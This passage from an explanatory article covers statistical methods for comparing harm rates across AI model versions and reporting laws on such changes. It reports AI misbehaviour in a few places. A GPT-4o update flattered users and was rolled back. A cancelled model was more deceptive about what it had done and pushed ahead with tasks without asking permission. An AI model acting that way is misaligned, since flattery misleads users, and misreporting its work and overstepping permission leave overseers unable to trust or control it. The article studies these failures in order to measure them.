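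Earlier months can help with that choice by showing whether the gap or the ratio between the groups was more stable. The analyst can also run the calculation on two months from before the release, when the estimated effect should be close to zero. Passing this check doesn't prove the assumption, because something else could affect only one group in the month of the release. Randomising the order of release is better, because with many accounts the two groups' trends should then differ little. If the developer instead starts with its most forgiving customers, their trend may differ from that of the other customers.

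Another problem arises when a release has several waves and accounts that already have the new version are used for comparison while its effect is still changing. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon analysed this problem in 2021. Suppose version 2 causes 2 extra harms per 100,000 users in an account's first month with it and 6 in the second, as people come to trust it. The first wave gets version 2 in April and the second wave gets it in May. In May, the second wave's rate rises by 2, while the first wave's rises by another 4. An analyst who compared the second wave with the first would calculate 2 − 4 = −2 and conclude that the release reduced harm. The comparison group should contain only accounts that still have the old version.

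### The GPT-4o update that won its A/B tests

Even a well-randomised test can lead to a bad decision if it measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI was choosing among many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI gave the handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

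The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users and did too much to prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback to an earlier version on Monday.

According to OpenAI, its A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and usage. None of these measures sycophancy, and people who enjoy flattery may score a flattering model higher on all three. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as an extra reward in training the update, so the test partly checked whether that training had worked. Users probably did prefer HH, but OpenAI was wrong to treat their preference as evidence that the update was good for them.

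Going back to the earlier version didn't solve the whole problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a March version called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. An A/B test only compares a new version with the old one, so if each version is slightly more sycophantic than the last, every difference may look small enough to accept. A developer can guard against this by keeping an older version in the test or by setting a maximum acceptable rate of sycophancy.

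After the episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Few randomised safety comparisons are public

Few developers have published randomised comparisons of model versions on safety outcomes. The clearest example from 2025 and 2026 is OpenAI's early A/B tests of GPT-5, in which sycophancy was 69% to 75% lower than with GPT-4o. OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and did not report the number of users or a margin of error.

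Outsiders can't randomise a company's traffic, so they usually compare whatever versions people happened to use. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 health conversations from chat histories donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and used a Gemini model to rate the safety of the replies. Among 240 people who had used both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini flagged 19.0% of GPT-5 conversations and 27.8% of GPT-5.1 conversations as high-risk.

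Comparing the same people across model versions removes lasting differences between users, such as a chronic illness, but not differences in timing. People generally used GPT-5.1 later, when they may have been sicker or more willing to ask ChatGPT about serious symptoms. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that they can't fully separate the model's effect from the effect of when people used it.

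The scoring may also have contributed. A conversation counted as high-risk if any reply in it did, so longer conversations had more chances to be flagged. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may keep conversations going for longer. If GPT-5.1 did so, the extra risk is part of its total effect, even if each reply was as safe as before. Randomly assigning people to GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 in the same weeks would have removed the timing problem.

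### Four weeks with a chatbot

Researchers can also recruit people and randomise them. In a trial published in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). OpenAI says that an ethics board approved the trial and that the researchers registered their plan in advance.

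The trial didn't compare model versions, but it shows that a long assignment can use surveys to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A developer can't reliably judge these outcomes from a transcript, and a test lasting a few days would probably miss slow changes in them.

Participants were less lonely on average at the end. According to the trial's write-up, this was especially true with the engaging voice, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice mode made no difference. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the average improvement may have had causes other than the chatbot, such as regression to the mean if people joined when they felt unusually lonely.

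The most widely reported result was that the heaviest users fared worst. Average use was only about five minutes a day. The researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chatted more. To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random.

### Rare harms

The MIT trial was also far too small to study the most serious outcomes. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is less than one person among 981 typical users. An A/B test with 10,000 users in each group would include about seven such people per group.

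A developer can enlarge the test, run it for longer, or combine several tests of the same two versions. It can also concentrate on users whose earlier conversations suggest a high risk, as long as it selects them before assigning versions. Or it can count a more common warning sign, such as replies that encourage a false belief. It then needs evidence that the warning sign rises and falls with the harm, which thumbs ratings did not do in the GPT-4o tests.

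### People who switch versions or leave

Some users assigned to version 2 will find a way back to the old version. Suppose version 2 causes 10 extra harms per 100,000 people who use it, and 20% of its group switch back at once. Comparing everyone by the version they were first assigned will show only 8 extra harms per 100,000. Dividing by 0.8, the share who stayed, gives the effect of 10 per 100,000 on those who stayed, as long as the brief contact with version 2 didn't affect the people who switched.

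Excluding users who switch versions breaks the balance that random assignment created. If people switch because version 2 has upset them, the group that remains will look safer than the group originally assigned to it.

People who leave altogether are harder to deal with. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor and felt they had lost a friend. If such people moved to another company's chatbot, OpenAI's figures for emotional reliance would improve even if those people were no better off. A developer should therefore report how many people left each group and survey a sample of those who left. If many more left one group than the other, the remaining users' harm rates can't be fairly compared.

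### When one user's version affects another user

The usual analysis assumes that a user's outcome depends only on the version assigned to that user. This assumption fails if version 2 writes insecure code for one user and a colleague on version 1 builds on it. Some of the harm then appears in version 1's group, so the difference between the versions looks smaller than it is. The developer can avoid this by assigning each company or team to a single version, but it will then usually need more users, because people who work together tend to have similar outcomes.

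The product can also let one group affect the other. The GPT-5 system card describes a router that chooses which model answers, and that OpenAI continuously trains on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. If two groups in a test shared such a router, the reactions of one group could change which model answered the other. Freezing the router during the test, or giving each group its own copy, would prevent this.

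### Effects that take months

Immediate and later effects can differ. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week study in which students chatted with a caring chatbot, texted another student or kept a short journal. The chatbot users reported less negative mood after chatting than the journal group did after writing. But after two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. A one-day test of mood would have wrongly suggested that the chatbot relieved loneliness.

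OpenAI made a similar error with GPT-4o. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Longer studies often lack random assignment. 404 Media reports that researchers from the same lab as the texting study followed more than 2,000 people for twelve months and linked higher chatbot use to greater loneliness, but either could have caused the other.

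Keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version lets a developer compare versions over a long period. But developers release new versions every few months. If most users move from version 1 to 2 and then to 3 while the held-back group stays on version 1, the later difference between the groups measures the combined effect of both releases. To separate the effects of the two releases, the developer needs a second held-back group that stays on version 2.

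### Testing a version that may be worse

Doctors generally consider a trial ethical only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition known as *equipoise*. By the same standard, a developer that already has good evidence against a new version shouldn't test it on the public to get a more precise estimate. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. An A/B test might have shown how often this behaviour harmed users, but it would have had to expose them to that harm.

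When the evidence is mixed, a small randomised test can be more cautious than releasing a version to everyone. A full release also exposes people to an unknown risk, but without a comparison group that could reveal any harm. The developer should start with few users and decide in advance what result would end the test. If it checks the results every day, a chance fluctuation will eventually look alarming, so the stopping rule should allow for repeated checks.

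Consent is weaker in ordinary A/B tests than in the MIT trial. People in the trial knew they were in a study, while users of a commercial product may have agreed only to general terms of service. An independent ethics review would help, particularly for tests that involve teenagers or people in distress. Excluding these people protects them during the test, but the developer then won't learn how the new version responds to them until they are already using it.

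Users held back on the old version may be left with a less safe model. The developer should end the comparison once the new version is clearly better, and give both groups urgent safeguards, such as crisis hotlines, from the start.

### Early access by invitation

Many releases start with a small group of volunteers or users chosen by the developer. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for people who want to give feedback before a launch. Such testers can find problems, but they aren't a random sample. They may know more about AI than other users, check its answers more carefully and depend on it less for company. The cyberdefenders to whom Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 are even less typical. If early users have a lower harm rate than everyone else, the difference may be due to who they are rather than which version they used.

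A developer can turn early access into an experiment by inviting more volunteers than it has places for and choosing among them at random. Those not chosen keep the old version and serve as the comparison group. This gives a fair comparison for the volunteers, though the rest of the public may react differently.

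## What should a fair comparison of two versions report?

Few developers will run a randomised test for every release. Even a good test gives one figure for the whole release, without separating the model's answers from the requests the model attracted. A developer that has kept its conversations can separate the two by replaying and regrading those conversations. The design proposed below combines methods that hospital statisticians and AI developers have tried separately, but the combination is untested.

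### Eight harm rates instead of two

The model, the traffic and the grader can all change between one published harm rate and the next. Each can be old or new, so there are eight combinations. Live use supplies only the two in which all three are old or all three are new.

In the coding-and-advice example, version 1 had 48 harms per 100,000 conversations and version 2 had 79. Suppose the developer also replaces its grader, and the new one flags 20% more outputs of every kind, perhaps because it catches 90% of harmful outputs where the old one caught 75%. The eight rates are then:

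| | Old grader, old model | Old grader, new model | New grader, old model | New grader, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old traffic | **48** | 36.4 | 57.6 | 43.7 |
| New traffic | 105 | 79 | 126 | **94.8** |

The developer observes the two figures in bold. It gets 57.6 by having the new grader mark version 1's saved outputs, and 79 by having the old grader mark version 2's. The other four figures need replay, in which each version answers the openings of the other's conversations and both graders mark the replies.

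Changing one thing at a time, the rate goes from 48 to 36.4 with the new model, to 79 with the new traffic as well, and to 94.8 with the new grader too. The raw rate has nearly doubled, although the new model cut harm by 24%. The traffic multiplied the rate by 2.17 and the grader multiplied it by 1.2:

$$\frac{94.8}{48}=\underbrace{0.758}_{\text{model}}\times\underbrace{2.17}_{\text{traffic}}\times\underbrace{1.2}_{\text{grader}}=1.975$$

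These figures depend on replays giving the same rate as live use, which OpenAI's replays didn't always do. The developer should therefore also have each version answer openings from that version's own traffic, to compare replays only with other replays.

### Why the order of the swaps matters

The 24% describes version 2 answering version 1's traffic. If the developer changes the traffic first, the rate goes from 48 to 105 and then to 79, and the new model cuts harm by 25%. The order hardly affects the percentages here, but it has a large effect on the number of harms per 100,000:

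| | Smallest change | Largest change | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | −11.6 | −31.2 | −20.9 |
| New traffic | +42.6 | +68.4 | +54.5 |
| New grader | +7.3 | +21.0 | +13.2 |

The new model reduces harm by about a quarter whatever the starting level, so the absolute reduction is larger when the traffic is riskier and the grader catches more.

The percentages agree only because version 2 improved by similar proportions in coding and advice, and the new grader flags 20% more of everything. If the new grader instead added 15.8 false alarms per 100,000 to every cell, the live rate would still be 94.8. But the rate it measured on the old traffic would fall by only 18%, from 63.8 to 52.2, because both figures would include the same false alarms.

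The developer should therefore report the range for each factor and say which traffic and grader produce each end. An average of the two ends is misleading when they have opposite signs. In the earlier example of a release that attracted risky requests, version 2 was 11% safer on the old traffic and 11% more dangerous on the new. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that changing the model hardly mattered.

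### Splitting the traffic factor

The grid doesn't show why people asked for more advice. A held-back group, a random set of users who stay on version 1, can help. Suppose the share of this group's conversations that are about advice rises from 20% before the release to 35% in the weeks after. Under the old grader, the group's harm rate in those weeks is 76.5 and version 2's is 79. The total release effect is then only +2.5, and most of the rise from 48 would have happened without the release.

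Replay can split the +2.5 further. If version 2 answered the held-back group's conversation openings, its rate would be 57.7 harms per 100,000. Its better answers therefore removed 18.8 harms per 100,000, and the extra advice conversations it attracted added 21.3. Without the held-back group, the developer should call the traffic factor unexplained rather than attribute it to the users.

### What to publish

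A report on version 2 could look like this. All the figures are invented, and every row after the published rates uses the new grader.

| Item | Entry for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Questions, fixed before anyone counted harms | Does version 2 answer version 1's users more safely? Did the release raise or lower harm overall? |
| Rates as published at the time | 48 → 94.8 |
| Each version on its own traffic | 57.6 → 94.8 |
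| Both versions on version 1's traffic | 57.6 → 43.7 |
| Both versions on version 2's traffic | 126 → 94.8 |
| Rates by kind of conversation | Coding 12 → 9.6, advice 240 → 180 |
| Case mix | Advice 20% → 50% of conversations |
| Harmful conversations flagged per month | 5,760 of 10 million → 18,960 of 20 million |
| System changes | The date of every change to prompts, filters, routing, access and prices |
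| Grader checks | Flags from both graders on the same outputs, and the share of flags that people confirmed for each version |
| No overlap | Share and harm rate of conversations that only one version could handle |
| Traffic left out | Share of use that the sample excludes, such as business accounts |

A fair comparison should report a confidence interval for each rate and for the difference between them. If the developer graded 500,000 independent conversations for each version, the fall of 13.9 per 100,000, from 57.6 to 43.7, would have a 95% interval from 5.1 to 22.7.

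Readers can use the rates for each kind of conversation to calculate a standardised rate for their own mix of uses. For example, a software company whose staff use the model for coding 95% of the time can calculate that its rate would fall from 23.4 to 18.1, even though the developer's overall rate rose.

The monthly total more than tripled in this example. Someone planning crisis support or staffing a complaints team needs that total more than a standardised rate.

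Conversations with no comparable counterpart in the other version need a separate row, because silently omitting them could make a release look safer than it is in its newest uses.

### How many conversations does it take?

The developer also has to decide how many conversations to grade. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (*80% power*) and accepts a 5% chance of finding one when there is none (the *5% level*). If the two versions' harm rates, written as proportions, are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each version needs about

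$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent conversations. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 10 and 7.5 per 100,000, $n$ is about 2.2 million, enough to expect 220 harms from one version and 165 from the other.

| Old rate per 100,000 | New rate per 100,000 | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 220,000 |
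| 48 | 36.4 | 490,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 470,000 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 9 | 15 million |
| 1 | 0.75 | 22 million |

Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations for each of three GPT-5 models. With samples of that size, a real fall from 48 to 36.4 would produce a statistically significant result only about 43% of the time, so a developer that finds "no significant difference" with so few conversations has learned little about whether the versions differ.

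Replay can reduce the sample size needed because both versions answer the same openings. Openings on which both fail, or both succeed, don't affect the difference between them. Suppose that per 100,000 openings, version 1 fails on 10, version 2 fails on 7.5, and both fail on the same 5. Then only version 1 fails on 5 and only version 2 fails on 2.5, so the versions disagree on 7.5 per 100,000, and about 940,000 openings are enough.

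Sampling more of the risky openings also helps. In the earlier example, 0.05% of messages showed suicidal thoughts and accounted for 5 of the 7 harms per 100,000. If the developer raised such messages to about 3% of the sample and reweighted the results, it would need only about a third as many messages for the same precision. It would first have to find those messages with a classifier, and any the classifier missed would remain as rare in the sample as before.

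### Repeat users and many categories

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but one person in a crisis may have many harmful conversations. Statisticians call this *clustering*. If each user contributes $m$ conversations, the developer needs to multiply its sample by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two conversations of the same user. When harms are rare, $\rho$ is roughly the chance that another of a user's conversations is harmful, given that one is. With 20 conversations per user and a chance of 5%, the factor is 1.95, so the 2.2 million conversations become 4.3 million.

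A service with hundreds of millions of users can mostly avoid this problem by sampling a small fraction of conversations, so that few people appear twice. The problem is harder to avoid for coding agents and business products, where a few companies may produce much of the traffic. In those cases, the developer should calculate its confidence intervals by resampling whole companies, not single conversations.

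Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 20 kinds of harm at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64% when the tests are independent. The developer can test each category at 0.25% instead (5% divided by 20), but then it needs 1.9 times as many conversations. Or it can name one or two main outcomes in advance and treat the other categories as leads to check in new data. Similarly, Williams and colleagues registered a single test of their forecasts' average accuracy over 20 categories.

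### Watching the rate after the release

A single before-and-after comparison can come too late if a model starts to cause more harm in its third week. Hospitals can track outcomes case by case with a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart. The ordinary chart has the same weakness as a raw harm rate, because it can signal a problem when the patients are simply sicker. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) corrected this in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* by adjusting each patient's score for risk.

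Their chart keeps a running total $X_t$, which starts at zero and never falls below it. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, each patient changes the total by $W_t$:

$$X_t=\max(0,\;X_{t-1}+W_t),\qquad W_t=y_t\log 2-\log(1+p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the patient's predicted risk, and $y_t$ is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67 to the total, while the death of a very ill patient may add only 0.26. Survival subtracts 0.02 for the first patient and 0.43 for the second. The chart signals when the total reaches a chosen limit.

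Steiner and colleagues tried the chart on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre. With a limit of 4.5, it would give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or once every nine years at that centre. If the odds of death doubled, it would signal after 215 patients on average. A simpler chart of observed minus expected deaths, set to the same false alarm rate, would take 485 patients.

The death rate among the trainee surgeons' patients there was 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall. Unadjusted charts signalled that the trainees were unusually good and that something was wrong with one experienced surgeon's results. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees got easier patients. Experienced surgeons also took over when a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, and the case counted as the experienced surgeon's. A fallback rule that hands a difficult conversation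 to another model can distort two models' records in the same way, and adjusting for the opening message wouldn't correct the distortion.

A developer could take the predicted risks from version 1 and start the chart on the day it releases version 2. Harms are so rare that a harmful reply adds about 0.69 to the total in any kind of conversation, so the adjustment comes from how much harmless conversations subtract. At version 1's original rates, 1,000 harmless advice conversations subtract 2.0 and 1,000 harmless coding conversations subtract 0.1. If the model stayed the same and advice grew from 20% to 50% of conversations, an unadjusted chart would drift upwards and pass 4.5 after about 18,000 conversations, while the adjusted chart would not drift upwards.

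The limit of 4.5 suits a centre with 1,000 operations a year, but a chatbot with millions of conversations a day needs a higher one. Raising the limit to 10 would make false alarms a few hundred times rarer, while a real doubling of harm would take only slightly more than twice as long to detect. The developer should recheck the limit when its traffic changes. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a changing patient mix could almost double the expected number of false alarms, even on a chart that adjusts for patient risk.

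A developer should also keep at least one chart with a fixed older baseline. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998) describes an earlier method that compares recent deaths with a continually updated record. Steiner and colleagues object that this updating can hide a gradual deterioration.

A signal shows more harm than expected, but not why. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths that triggered the signal. For a model, reviewers should read the flagged conversations and check whether the grader, a filter or the router changed in the days before it.

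### Privacy, cost and trust

The grid requires old conversations, which people have good reason not to want a company to keep for years. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed it, removed identifying details automatically and published only totals and rates. A developer could also run its replays soon after a release, delete the openings and keep the counts. Without the openings, it couldn't apply a later grader to those conversations, so it might ask some users for permission to keep a small set permanently. It should also merge small groups before publishing, since a row on self-harm conversations in one small country might describe three people.

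The cost depends on how many cells the developer fills. Four replays of 2.2 million openings each require 8.8 million new replies. Grading these and the 4.4 million live replies once takes 13.2 million grades. At an invented price of one cent per reply or grade, the total is $220,000, which a large developer could pay for a major release. The old grader isn't needed for most of the grid, because its published figure of 48 already links the old figures to the new ones. A small developer could have both versions answer only version 1's openings, which halves the number of replays and still gives the fixed-population effect.

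A developer could choose groups that favour its new model, so it should fix the groups in advance and show those from its previous report next to any new ones. The overall figures in the grid don't depend on the groups, but the developer still chooses the weeks, the grader and the traffic to exclude, so it should fix these in advance too. If it finds a mistake afterwards, it should publish the results from before and after the correction.

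Outsiders can't check the live rates without the logs, and replays of public conversations are only a rough substitute. Sheahan and Carroll compared how five OpenAI models ranked on each kind of misbehaviour in public chats and in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Outsiders usually have to grade without seeing the models' reasoning, but this raised the average error across misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Outsiders could use such a replay to question a developer's claim that a new version is much safer, but it is too rough to confirm a 24% improvement.

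No sample is large enough to show that a severe harm never occurs. Sheahan and Carroll note that a harm with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. A developer that finds no cases in 100,000 conversations should therefore report a rate "below about 3 per 100,000", not zero. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10 million with the same confidence, it would need about 30 million conversations with no cases.

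For such harms, the developer should describe each case and run tests designed to provoke the harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, has a similar rule for serious incidents. The developer has ten days to send a first report after learning that its model's involvement led to a death. The final report includes an analysis of the causes and any patterns in near misses. Two incidents under version 2 and one under version 1 don't show that version 2 is more dangerous, but any of the three may reveal a fault that needs fixing.

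### What laws ask about changes between versions

Existing rules require some of the information in the proposed report, but none of those described here requires comparable harm rates from real use. The European code requires the most of this information. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, covering how the model differs from their others, how people have used it and how its test scores compare across versions. They have to update the report if the model's use changes materially. For their most capable models, they also have to update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a list of changes.

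The code's standards for testing would suit a comparison of versions too. They cover large enough samples, statistical power, confounding variables and hiding from human graders any information that might bias them. However, the code concerns *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so a rise in bad medical advice might not count. The public gets at most a summary, and a developer doesn't need to publish even that if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, a model must score no higher on tests of capability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known differences that would materially raise it. The developer doesn't have to compare how often the two models cause harm in use.

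California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. The report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to compare the model with its predecessor. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that wouldn't cover a misleading claim that a new version flatters its users less.

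*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law, so the details may still change. The paper describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Harm rates that readers can compare across versions would serve that purpose better than a new set of test scores for each release.

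New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. New York also requires a report for new or substantially modified models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors will check whether companies follow their own published standards. A developer could therefore include its plan for comparing versions in its framework and have an auditor confirm that it followed the plan, at least for the catastrophic risks the law covers.

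There is no comparable federal law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would set up government-run or independent evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could check a comparison of two versions only if the developer gave them the saved openings, both graders and the date of every system change.
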